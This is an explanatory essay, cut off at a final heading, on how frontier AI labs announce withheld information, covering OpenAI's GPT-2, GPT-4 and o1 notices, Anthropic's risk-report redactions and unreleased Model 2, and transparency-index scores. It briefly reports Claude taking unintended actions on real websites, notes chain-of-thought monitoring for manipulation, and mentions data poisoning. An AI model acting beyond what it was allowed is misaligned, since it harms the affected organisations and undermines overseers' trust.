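# How frontier AI labs disclose that they are withholding information

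## What is an announced omission?

An announced omission is a statement in a published document that the publisher has left out specified information. AI companies often make such statements. In a well-known case, OpenAI declined in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) to give the model's size, design or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). More recent cases also concern danger. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, publishes reports on the risks its models pose and marks where it has removed some passages.

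### The labs and their documents

A frontier lab is one of the few companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviews labs' risk reports. Outsiders can use the models these companies sell, but they cannot see how a lab trained them, what its internal tests found, or which models it keeps for its own staff. Much of what the public knows about this comes from documents that the labs write about themselves.

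The oldest kind is the technical report, which describes a model and its performance like a scientific paper. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 contains exam results (a score in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam), comparisons with other models, and evidence that the company had predicted part of the model's performance from much smaller ones. Technical reports mainly suit researchers, who want to understand a result and build on it.

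A system card is a report that a lab publishes with a model, describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI attached one to the GPT-4 report, covering risks such as disinformation, loss of privacy and cyberattacks, and the steps it had taken against them. Customers read system cards when deciding whether to rely on a model, and journalists and safety researchers read them too.

In a safety framework, a lab sets out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protections such a model would need. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, which the company describes as voluntary. One of its thresholds concerns AI that could substitute for the scarce human experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons.

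A risk report is a periodic document in which a lab argues how large the risks from its models are. Anthropic published the first under its current policy in February 2026 and plans a new one every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains that, unlike a system card, it covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff use, and weighs the safeguards along with the models. It also ends with a judgment of the risks, rating the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, for example, as "very low but not negligible". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute on AI governance, notes that a lab can also use a risk report to put on record that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

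Different readers get different versions of the same risk report. Anthropic has committed to giving the full version to at least 200 employees, a version with minimal redactions to all staff with regular clearance, and a version with few or no redactions to outside reviewers. A redaction is the removal of words or passages from a document that exists in a fuller version. Anthropic tried a similar arrangement with its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), showing the redacted passages to an internal review team, its technical staff and METR. Anyone can read the public version, and its readers include reporters, legislators and independent commentators. One commentator, the blogger thezvi, worked through all 186 pages of the August 2026 edition in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

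### The four parts of a notice

A notice is the wording a publisher uses to announce an omission. In a complete notice, the lab states that it is withholding information, what kind of information it is, why it is withholding it, and whether it is material, meaning that it would change a careful reader's conclusion.

Few notices answer all four questions. The contents list of Anthropic's February report includes the entry "[Appendix redacted]" between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model). A reader can tell that an appendix exists and where it sits, but not what it is about.

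Anthropic gave more information about its omissions in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), an account of cases in which Claude had done things on real websites that it should not have done. The company wrote that it was not naming the organisations involved and was giving less detail about each case than it otherwise would, because names could expose weaknesses in the organisations' systems and the organisations had asked for anonymity. Anthropic thus disclosed that it was withholding information, what kind and why, but not whether the information was material. It also wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", but that is a claim about the cases, not the omissions, and a reader would need some of the missing detail to check it.

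Conversely, readers sometimes learn whether an omission is important but almost nothing else about it. METR attaches a redaction summary to its assessments, stating whether a lab removed anything from METR's text and whether METR's findings depend on what was removed. In its pilot study, METR wrote that, except where noted, no further redacted information from any of the four companies was important to its conclusions. Readers cannot tell from this whether the companies redacted anything unimportant.

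METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, opens with a notice that has all four parts. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, quoted Anthropic's reason (the material could help rival developers move faster), and included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR explained that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove, so even this notice gives a limited account of what kind of thing was missing.

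Anthropic's policy divides the four parts between the company and an outside reviewer. The company promises to disclose that each redaction in a public risk report exists, and to aim for a brief justification, which it warns will often be "very high-level". It asks the reviewer to describe the general nature of the redactions and to judge whether any of them bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report. But the policy requires a full outside review only under certain conditions, so a reader may learn only that something was redacted and, briefly, why.

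One of those conditions is that the report is "significantly redacted", which Anthropic defines in a way that makes a useful test. A report meets the definition when the redactions remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". This test is slightly broader than materiality. For example, a missing table might confirm everything a lab has claimed and so change nobody's conclusion, but outsiders would still need it to check the claim.

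### Four forms

Announced omissions take four main forms. The mildest in tone is the statement of scope, such as "this report does not cover X". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a heading for considerations outside the scope of its section on misalignment, the problem of AI systems acting against their makers' intentions. Statements of scope are hard to interpret because a lab can truthfully write one about a subject it knows nothing about. A lab that writes "We do not cover the model's effect on employment" may have an unpublished study or may never have run one, and it is omitting something only if it has the study. OpenAI's statement about GPT-4 counts as an announced omission because the company plainly knew how large the model was.

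A marked redaction leaves less doubt that something was withheld, since there must have been text to remove. It also shows readers where the missing text was and sometimes how long it was. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted one incident in full from the August report. Anthropic had also given an instance of Claude access to internal records, had it review the draft, and published the review. In it, Claude ranked the redacted incident among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models and argued that Anthropic could have printed an abstracted version. Part of the notice therefore came from Claude's review, which gives readers some idea of how much the incident matters.

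In the third form, the lab publishes a summary and labels it as one. Anthropic did this with its account of Claude's actions on real websites. It also described the safety failures in the August report as a "representative sample", a phrase thezvi cited as a reason for some worry. The label matters because a reader who mistakes a sample for a complete list will undercount the failures. Some labelled summaries withhold nothing. METR put only the executive summary of its pilot study on its newsletter page, but told readers where to find the full study.

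Lastly, a lab may announce that it is withholding a whole result or a whole model. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had a model, which it called Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, then one of its strongest models. It said it had no plans to release Model 2. The public cannot use or test the model, but Anthropic published several pages describing it. thezvi noted that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

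### Silence, refusal and falsehood

A lab makes a silent omission when it leaves out information without saying so, and readers see no sign that anything is missing. After reading the August report, thezvi judged it moderately good news, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Marked redactions, however many, can't confirm that presumption, because they show only that a lab marks some of its omissions. Readers have to trust that it marks them all.

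An explicit statement that nothing was removed helps readers more than silence does. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, says that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and that it redacted nothing. Without that statement, a reader who knew of these rights could not have told whether anything had been removed.

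A report may also leave out information because the lab didn't know it, which is a failure of investigation rather than disclosure. The Next Web reported that between May 2025 and April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with outside contractors, about 133 million exchanges in all. Anthropic published its February report during that period, and in August it wrote that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Readers can't distinguish this kind of oversight from a deliberate, unannounced omission by reading the report alone.

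An omission becomes visible when someone has asked a question and not received a full answer. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar listed questions about security incidents that the company had not fully answered. These included which models and what time period Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether the three incidents it had found were the only ones. Someone who read only Anthropic's answers would have had to think of these questions themselves to notice what was missing.

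A refusal to confirm or deny is not an announced omission, because it doesn't reveal whether there is anything to withhold. Readers learn nothing from "We do not discuss whether we have run such tests" if the lab gives the same answer when it has nothing to hide. If the lab refuses only when the answer is awkward, readers can infer the answer from the refusal.

A false statement goes further than any of these. If a lab writes "we found no problem" after finding one, it gives readers a new belief that it knows is wrong, whereas silence leaves their beliefs unchanged.

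### One result, five sentences

A hypothetical example shows the differences. Suppose a lab called Larch uses ten practice networks to test whether its new model can break into computer networks without human help. Larch's previous model got into one, and the new model gets into seven. Before the test, Larch's staff had agreed that five would be cause for alarm. The lab must now decide what to publish.

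| Version | What Larch publishes | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | "We tested the model on coding, mathematics and science." | Nothing about break-ins. The reader may suppose that Larch ran no such test. |
| Bare notice | "We have left some test results out of this report." | Unseen results exist. They could concern anything. |
| Notice with kind and reason | "We tested whether the model can break into networks. We are withholding the results because the details could help attackers." | The subject of the test and Larch's motive, but not how the model did. |
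| Notice with materiality | The same, and then: "The results passed our level of alarm and raised our estimate of the risk." | The result was bad by Larch's own standard. How bad remains unknown. |
| Full disclosure | "The model broke into seven of ten practice networks. Our last model managed one, and our level of alarm was five." A description of the test follows. | The result and the yardstick. The reader can disagree with Larch about what they mean. |

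The largest step in the table is from kind and reason to materiality. Larch could print the same kind-and-reason notice even if the model had failed on all ten networks. Materiality adds one sentence, which rules that out without giving attackers a technique they could use.

Such notices raise the questions of whether announcing a gap preserves trust and when the announcement itself misleads. If Larch stays silent, it loses no trust until somebody finds out, whereas a bare notice may arouse suspicion the same day. It is not obvious whether readers will trust the lab more for being candid or less for withholding information. Every word of Larch's notice about helping attackers is true, but a reader who takes it for routine caution will still think the model safer than Larch knows it to be. The notice is then a half-truth, a literally true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out.

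## What have frontier labs said they leave out?

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues any text a user supplies, and said it would not release the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists three things the company was keeping back: the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI feared people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, and mentioned misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. It released a much smaller model, code for generating text with it, and a technical paper.

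When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it described the model in some detail. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI said it had chosen pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least three "karma", the site's measure of approval. It acknowledged that some researchers had the technical ability to reproduce the model, but it hoped that withholding its own copy would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

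OpenAI also promised to discuss the subject publicly again in six months, and published an update after three. By then it had adopted what it called staged release, in which it released increasingly large versions of GPT-2 and allowed time to study the effects of each. In May 2019 it released a version with 345 million parameters to the public and shared two larger versions, including the full model, with partners in AI and security research. It also published part of the training data and a large collection of the model's output, which others could use to study how to detect such text.

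In November, OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, including its weights, after withholding it for about nine months. It had published only part of the dataset. Larger language models had appeared since August, but OpenAI kept to its staged release plan because it wanted the field to have one complete example of the process. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions already available and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. Two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, had replicated GPT-2 in August.

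OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, also gave many technical details, including the number of parameters (175 billion), the number of layers, the training compute, and a table of the data sources with each one's share of training. But it identified two of the sources only as "Books1" and "Books2", and gave little information about them beyond the fact that they are collections of books from the internet.

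### The GPT-4 notice

OpenAI had published a description of GPT-2 while withholding the model, but in March 2023 it let customers use GPT-4 without describing how it was built. In one sentence of the GPT-4 report's section on scope and limitations, OpenAI wrote that the report gave "no further details" about the model's size and architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method "or similar". It gave two reasons, the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models.

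"Further" means beyond the details OpenAI had given in the preceding sentences. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in documents that were publicly available or licensed from other companies. It then adjusted the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer a model's behaviour. This description would also have fit many other chat models at the time.

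More specific details appear elsewhere in the report, usually where a reader needs them to interpret a result. OpenAI disclosed in one footnote that it left BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, out of its results because parts of it had accidentally got into the training data. In another, it disclosed that it deliberately trained GPT-4 on some of the practice problems that come with a test of school mathematics. Both are facts about dataset construction, which the notice lists as withheld.

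The section on predicting GPT-4's performance shows how OpenAI could publish a finding about training compute without giving the amount. Before training finished, the company had forecast the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. It did this by fitting a curve to the results of much smaller models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The forecast was accurate, but OpenAI's charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Readers can see that the smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and judge how impressive the forecast was, but they cannot work out how much compute any of the models used.

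Because the notice's list ends with "or similar", a reader can't tell whether OpenAI decided to withhold a detail not on the list, such as how long the training took, or didn't think to include it. If the list had been closed, the reader could have concluded that the notice didn't cover the training time.

After the notice, OpenAI said it was committed to independent auditing of its technologies and had set out some first steps and ideas in the system card. It also said it planned to give further technical details to "additional third parties", who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

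It is hard to tell whether OpenAI kept the second promise, partly because of how the company worded it. OpenAI had given a date for its review of the GPT-2 decision, but for GPT-4 it gave no date, named no recipients and did not commit to announcing that it had shared the details. Three years after making the promise, OpenAI took part in METR's pilot study of frontier risk, which is a form of outside scrutiny but not evidence that anyone received the missing details of GPT-4.

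### How Stanford scored the notice

The public record on GPT-4 had changed little by May 2024, when Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published the second edition of its Foundation Model Transparency Index. The Index scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. For that edition, the researchers asked companies to report on themselves and let them include previously unpublished information. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 questions. OpenAI disclosed nothing new about GPT-4's data size, training compute or hardware.

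Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the score sheet for GPT-4, gives the model a zero on each of those three questions and quotes OpenAI's notice as the justification. It also gives GPT-4 a zero on the wages of the people who prepared its training data, which the notice does not mention, and the justification is "Not disclosed". OpenAI therefore did not score higher on the Index for announcing what it had left out.

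The scorers also quoted the notice to explain zeros on subjects that OpenAI had not named: development time, energy use, carbon emissions and other environmental effects. They evidently took "or similar" to include these. They also wrote that the description was missing so many details that it was unclear whether OpenAI had augmented its data, for instance with machine-generated text.

A company could earn the point for training compute by reporting a figure rounded to one significant digit, such as 5 × 10^25 operations, and the point for data size with the same degree of rounding. OpenAI could have earned both points without disclosing precise figures.

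The GPT-4 report and its system card contain more information than the notice suggests. The scorers gave OpenAI points for naming the owner of its hardware (Microsoft Azure), describing the stages of training and their purposes, and explaining how it had filtered erotic content out of the data.

On several questions, the Index gives a company the point for reporting that it does not do something, such as filtering its data for harmful content, because that answers the question. A company that says it is withholding the answer gets no point. This is a sensible rule for an index of what the public knows, and partial credit for such notices would be easy to exploit, since any company could write one. However, the total score doesn't show how much of the missing information a company has admitted to withholding.

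### The 2025 Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, uses a rewritten set of 100 questions. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. None covers whether a company states what it is leaving out.

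The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these submitted their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers collected public information with help from AI agents and checked the agents' findings by hand. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect how little effort a company put into the exercise.

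The average score was just under 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a very good one. Anthropic got credit for nearly everything OpenAI got credit for, and for some other things too.

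The average fell partly because of the new questions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the changes included a stricter standard for what counts as disclosure. But the new questions can't easily explain why some companies' scores fell so much further than others. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and OpenAI lost 14 points, while Google lost 6 and Anthropic 5.

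Training data and training compute were among the subjects the 13 companies disclosed least about. OpenAI's 2023 notice had named both as information it was withholding. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Readers need to know this to judge whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

### The hidden reasoning of o1

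One of the new questions in 2025 was whether users can see the intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. In September 2024, OpenAI had decided not to show users the raw version of this text, called a "chain of thought", for its o1 model. The company announced the decision in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, under the heading "Hiding the Chains of Thought".

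OpenAI listed three considerations in its decision to hide the chain of thought from users: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain. It explained only the last at any length. If the chain is a faithful record of how the model reaches its answers, OpenAI can check it for problems such as an attempt to manipulate the user. For this to work, the model must be free to write what it "thinks", so OpenAI could not train the chain to be polite or to comply with its policies. A chain without that training may contain objectionable material, which OpenAI did not want to show users.

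This argument supports hiding some chains of thought, but OpenAI hid them all and didn't say how much competition had influenced the decision. The developer Simon Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train models on o1's reasoning. He wrote in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that he was "not at all happy" with the decision.

OpenAI acknowledged that hiding o1's chain of thought had disadvantages. To compensate, it trained o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the chain in its answer, and it showed users a model-written summary of the chain. It also published several chains of thought from an early version of o1 as examples. The GPT-4 notice covered a fixed set of facts about one model, whereas OpenAI withholds a new chain of thought each time someone uses o1, and the user cannot check the summary against it.

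### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic includes a standard notice about redactions in its risk reports and has changed the wording over time. In the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic gave two grounds for removing text, which were that it would "directly increase risks related to misuse" or that it would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree that no public benefit justified. In its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, published in early 2026, Anthropic extended the commercial ground to information that was "commercially sensitive or proprietary". In a later report, it dropped the word "directly" from the misuse ground.

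Both edits make the notice cover more, because proprietary information is not always commercially sensitive and text can add to the risk of misuse indirectly. But the changes are small, and Anthropic may have applied the same standard throughout.

A reader who comes across a redaction in one of these reports can't tell whether the missing words might help someone build a weapon or might help a competitor, because the notice covers the whole document and joins the two grounds with "or". In its scaling policy, Anthropic gives its training methods and the organisations it works with as examples of what redactions protect. Neither has an obvious connection with misuse. The number of redactions can be small. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions five passages in one report that METR could read and the public could not.

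### Model 2

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, published on 14 August, covers events up to 15 July and discusses two unreleased models under the names Model 1 and Model 2. According to thezvi, Anthropic described Model 1 as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and did not expect to deploy it widely even among its own staff. Model 2, the stronger model, was for internal use only.

The published figures make it hard to judge how far ahead Model 2 was. Anthropic called it a noticeable improvement for internal work, but a smaller step than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. On a general index of capability, it led Mythos 5 by only 1.5 points, which thezvi equated with about a month of progress. On the test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, its lead over Mythos 5 was much larger, at 12.5 percentage points. But Mythos 5 had done worse on that test than Mythos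 Preview, which scored 54.8%, and Model 2 led Mythos Preview by only 8 points. thezvi guessed that Anthropic had built Model 2 for research and had not given it a full range of general skills.

Outsiders can also only guess why Anthropic is keeping the model internal. thezvi suggested that Model 2 might be too specialised to sell or too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic might worry about helping others move faster. If the model is merely specialised, the public has little cause for concern, but if Anthropic considers it too dangerous to release, that is among the most important facts in the report.

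Before August, outsiders had reason to believe that no such model existed, because Anthropic had called Mythos 5 "the most capable model we have ever trained" in its system card. That may well have been true at the time. But labs publish system cards with the models they release, so someone who read only the cards would not have learned that the statement was out of date.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) both put the model in their headlines. Axios also reported that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web argued that both pieces of news were less serious than the report's account of months in which the biological weapons filters had not run on contractors'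 conversations. Anthropic had disclosed that failure openly, but most of the coverage led with the new risk rating.

Anthropic organised the report around misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, and did not include cyberattacks among the core threats. thezvi found this odd, although he understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own.

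### The notices compared

| Document | What the lab said it was withholding | Reason it gave | What it left unclear or unmentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 announcement, 2019 | The full model, the dataset and the training code | Misuse, such as deceptive or abusive text | Little, since OpenAI gave the model's size, the origin of its data and a date for a further discussion |
| GPT-4 report, 2023 | Architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, "or similar" | Competition and safety | How far "or similar" extends; the wages of data workers |
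| o1 announcement, 2024 | The raw chain of thought | User experience, competition and monitoring | The model's size and training data |
| Anthropic's risk reports, 2025 and 2026 | Marked passages and, in February 2026, a whole appendix | Misuse or commercial sensitivity | Which reason applies to which passage |
| Anthropic's August 2026 report, on Model 2 | The model itself | None that thezvi reports | Whether danger was a factor |

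In 2019, OpenAI gave misuse as its only reason. From 2023 on, every notice in the table that gives a reason includes a commercial one. The later notices also give a safety or monitoring reason, without indicating how much each contributed to the decision.

The entry for o1 in the last column is a silent omission. OpenAI devoted a section of the announcement to the hidden chain of thought, but it gave no parameter count or account of the training data, and did not say that it had left them out. Eighteen months earlier, it had acknowledged the same omissions in a sentence of the GPT-4 report. An announcement is less formal than a technical report, which may partly explain the difference. Still, a reader who saw one omission flagged so prominently could easily have assumed that there were no others.

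Silent omissions are easier to detect when a company has published the information before. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs told the Transparency Index that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity to train its model. In 2025 it disclosed neither its training compute nor its energy use, and a reader of only that year's disclosures would not have known that it had ever given the figures. Wan and colleagues record the change in a footnote and mention no explanation from the company. AI21 still had the third-highest score of the 13 companies.

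## Do the stated reasons for withholding hold up?

Labs usually state their reasons for withholding information in a few words and seldom argue for them. One way to test a reason is to ask whether the lab would still withhold the item if no other reason applied. If it would not, the lab is relying on something else, which it may or may not have mentioned. Reasons that fail this test individually can still be strong enough together, but a lab relying on a combination of reasons could say so.

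OpenAI published the size of GPT-2, when misuse was its only stated reason for withholding anything, but withheld the size of GPT-4, when it also cited competition. This suggests that concern about misuse alone would not have led OpenAI to withhold GPT-4's size. However, GPT-4 was far more capable, and OpenAI may have come to think that such details were more dangerous to publish.

### Commercial secrecy

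A lab that cites commercial secrecy assumes that its rivals lack the information and could profit from it, and that disclosure would hurt the lab more than it would help the public. Trade secret law sets similar conditions. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the information must not be generally known, it must be valuable to its holder because others lack it, and the holder must take reasonable precautions to protect it. The article adds that most companies simply assert trade secrecy, even for information that may not qualify.

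Trade secrecy plausibly justifies withholding a new training method or a carefully chosen mix of data. It does not justify withholding what rivals already know. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report requested by the state's governor, points out that a company loses little by publishing such information. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), a legal analysis, traces the trade secrecy case against mandatory disclosure to the claim that companies will innovate less if others can free-ride on their work. That claim does not obviously justify withholding bad news, because a rival has little use for learning that another company's model failed a safety test.

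Labs vary in how specifically they make the commercial argument. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions for the 2025 Transparency Index with the same sentence about proprietary information. Google gave reasons for particular items, arguing that disclosing training compute could help competitors infer its approach if they also had the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the training data.

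Google has a point, because these figures are linked. A common approximation for the training compute of a language model is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it learns from. If a lab disclosed that it had used 6 × 10^24 operations and 10 trillion tokens, anyone could work out that the model used about 100 billion parameters. Publishing two of the figures therefore amounts to publishing all three. But one figure alone leaves the other two open, even if a rival can make an educated guess from the usual ratio of data to parameters. Google's argument supports publishing one number, and Google used it to publish none.

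Other companies disclose much more. IBM reported to the Index that its Granite 3 8B model had cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final main training run. A frontier lab could reply that IBM has less of a technical lead to lose and sells small models to businesses, which want this kind of information before they buy. That reply is fair for training methods but less persuasive for model size, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta had released the weights of their flagship models in the Index, and anyone with the weights can count the parameters.

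### Misuse and information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for the misuse argument. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from detailed information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no details. For example, a capable team may only have to hear that a fission bomb is possible. An attention hazard arises when someone points to facts that are already public and so saves an attacker the trouble of searching for them.

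When a lab withholds something to prevent misuse, it assumes that some readers want to do harm, that the information would help them, and that they could not easily get it elsewhere. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper on testing models for dangerous abilities, identifies several kinds of information that might meet these conditions. Someone could train a model on a set of dangerous test questions, or reuse the prompts that best brought out a dangerous ability in testing. Even the test results alone could be hazardous if they persuaded a government to invest in a new weapon.

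If results alone are hazardous, a lab could cite misuse to justify withholding almost everything in a safety report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) would withhold less. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, they consulted 23 experts and wrote a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. One of their examples of good reporting is a test question about enhancing a pathogen. They black out the laboratory steps and the names of the pathogen and the trait, but the reader can still see what the question asks for, that the missing protocol is about 600 words long, and that the question is roughly average in difficulty for the test.

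Under the standard, a lab also reports how many questions the test had, how it scored the answers, and how people did on the same test or why a comparison wasn't feasible. If one of these details is too sensitive to publish, the lab can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement.

The single-reason test supports withholding only some details of a biological test protocol. A lab with no competitors would still have good reason to withhold the pathogen's name and the steps, but it would rarely have reason to withhold the number of questions and could usually publish the score.

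One objection is that secrecy also keeps out the people who might catch a lab's mistakes. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), a paper on whether publishing AI research reduces misuse, notes that openness gives outsiders some view of labs' projects, which they need to hold labs accountable. McCaslin and colleagues' independent body partly answers this objection, since someone outside the lab sees the evidence, but one body will notice less than a whole research field. Bostrom himself is wary of secrecy. He observes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide a secret may conclude that it is valuable.

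### Keeping test questions out of training data

A published test can end up in a model's training data by accident, which happened with part of BIG-bench and GPT-4. A developer could also deliberately train on the questions to pass an outside audit. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* compares this to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and suggests that developers and auditors keep some tests private.

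This reason applies to questions and answers, but not to scores, the grading method or the test writers' qualifications. Keeping a test private also prevents outsiders from judging whether it is any good. McCaslin and colleagues ask for at least one sample question and answer, with a note on whether the sample is typical. A lab that publishes one question loses only that question and can replace it.

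Publishers can also use a canary string, a long unique code that lets developers find a document and exclude it from training data. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) ends with one. People can still read the document, but the string keeps it out of training data only if developers look for it.

### Security of the lab's systems

A lab may fear that describing its defences would help someone steal its model weights or tamper with its training. This is a strong reason to withhold details of a weakness until the lab has repaired it, but a weak reason to withhold a general account of the defences. Wan and colleagues found that 8 of the 13 companies in the Index described how they protect the weights of their main model. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which cited security as a reason for not answering other questions. Some of the companies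 first published this information in response to the Index, so security was probably not why they had withheld it before.

Google also cited security as a reason for withholding information about its training data. An attacker who knows which websites a lab collects text from could plant material there to change how the next model behaves, which is called data poisoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts security, intellectual property and competition as legitimate reasons for limiting such information, but warns that researchers and auditors have more difficulty assessing how the data affects safety without it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists possible data poisoning among the reasons for disclosure. Both concerns are reasonable, and delaying disclosure may address both. An attacker could use a list of sites that a lab plans to use to choose where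 to plant text, whereas a list of sites it used last year would mostly help outsiders look for text that somebody has already planted.

### Privacy and legal duty

Some information is not the lab's to publish, such as users' conversations or the names of customers. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for not naming the organisations whose websites Claude had acted on. But privacy applies to little of what outsiders usually ask labs for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* finds that privacy could matter for a company's internal training data or detailed records of use, and is otherwise "overwhelmingly not an issue". Model size and training compute contain no personal information, and a lab can describe a failed safety test without identifying anyone.

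Contracts are harder to assess because a lab helps to write them. A company could agree to keep a data supplier's name secret and then cite the agreement as though someone else had imposed it. But the supplier may have refused to sell on any other terms. The Transparency Index generally gives a company the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the company is clear about what the contract requires. A clear account of the contract is more useful to readers than a general appeal to confidentiality, because they learn that an obligation exists and what it covers.

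### Helping others move faster

When Anthropic redacted METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, it gave a newer reason, that the details could help other developers move faster. This reason can be commercial, safety-related or both. In Bostrom's terms, the information is a competitiveness hazard if the harm is that a rival gains on the lab, and a development hazard if the harm is that dangerous technology arrives sooner, whoever builds it. He acknowledges that the line between the two is vague and that one technology can pose both.

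The safety version requires more assumptions. The lab must believe that faster progress is dangerous, and it must explain why its own progress is not part of the problem. Bostrom makes a similar point about military research. Because secrets leak, a country far ahead of its enemies may only speed up both sides by inventing new weapons. It might do better to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an adequate lead. A lab that withholds a technique but uses it to speed up its own work is not following that advice.

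The lab could answer that a lead gives it time to be careful. Outsiders can partly check this by watching how the lab uses its lead, for instance whether it delays a release to finish safety work.

Another concern, raised in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, is that a developer who learns from a rival's results that it is falling behind may rush its own release and spend less time on safety. The paper still suggests that developers promptly tell each other about unexpected or important alignment problems, normally with only a high-level description of the training, and report when a model passes certain thresholds of dangerous ability.

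What a lab shares in confidence is evidence of whether it withholds information because it is worried about the pace of AI or about its market share. Showing the material to a regulator, or to reviewers bound to secrecy, gives rivals little help if the recipients keep it safe. A lab worried about the pace of AI has a reason to share it, because a government can respond to fast progress only if it knows about it. A lab worried about its market share has less to gain, though it might still share the material to look trustworthy. Sharing is therefore weak evidence of a safety motive, and refusing to share even with a secure regulator is stronger evidence against one. Giving rivals techniques that make models safer but not more capable would also be evidence of a safety motive, since a purely commercial lab might prefer to keep those too.

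### The mixed reasons for GPT-4

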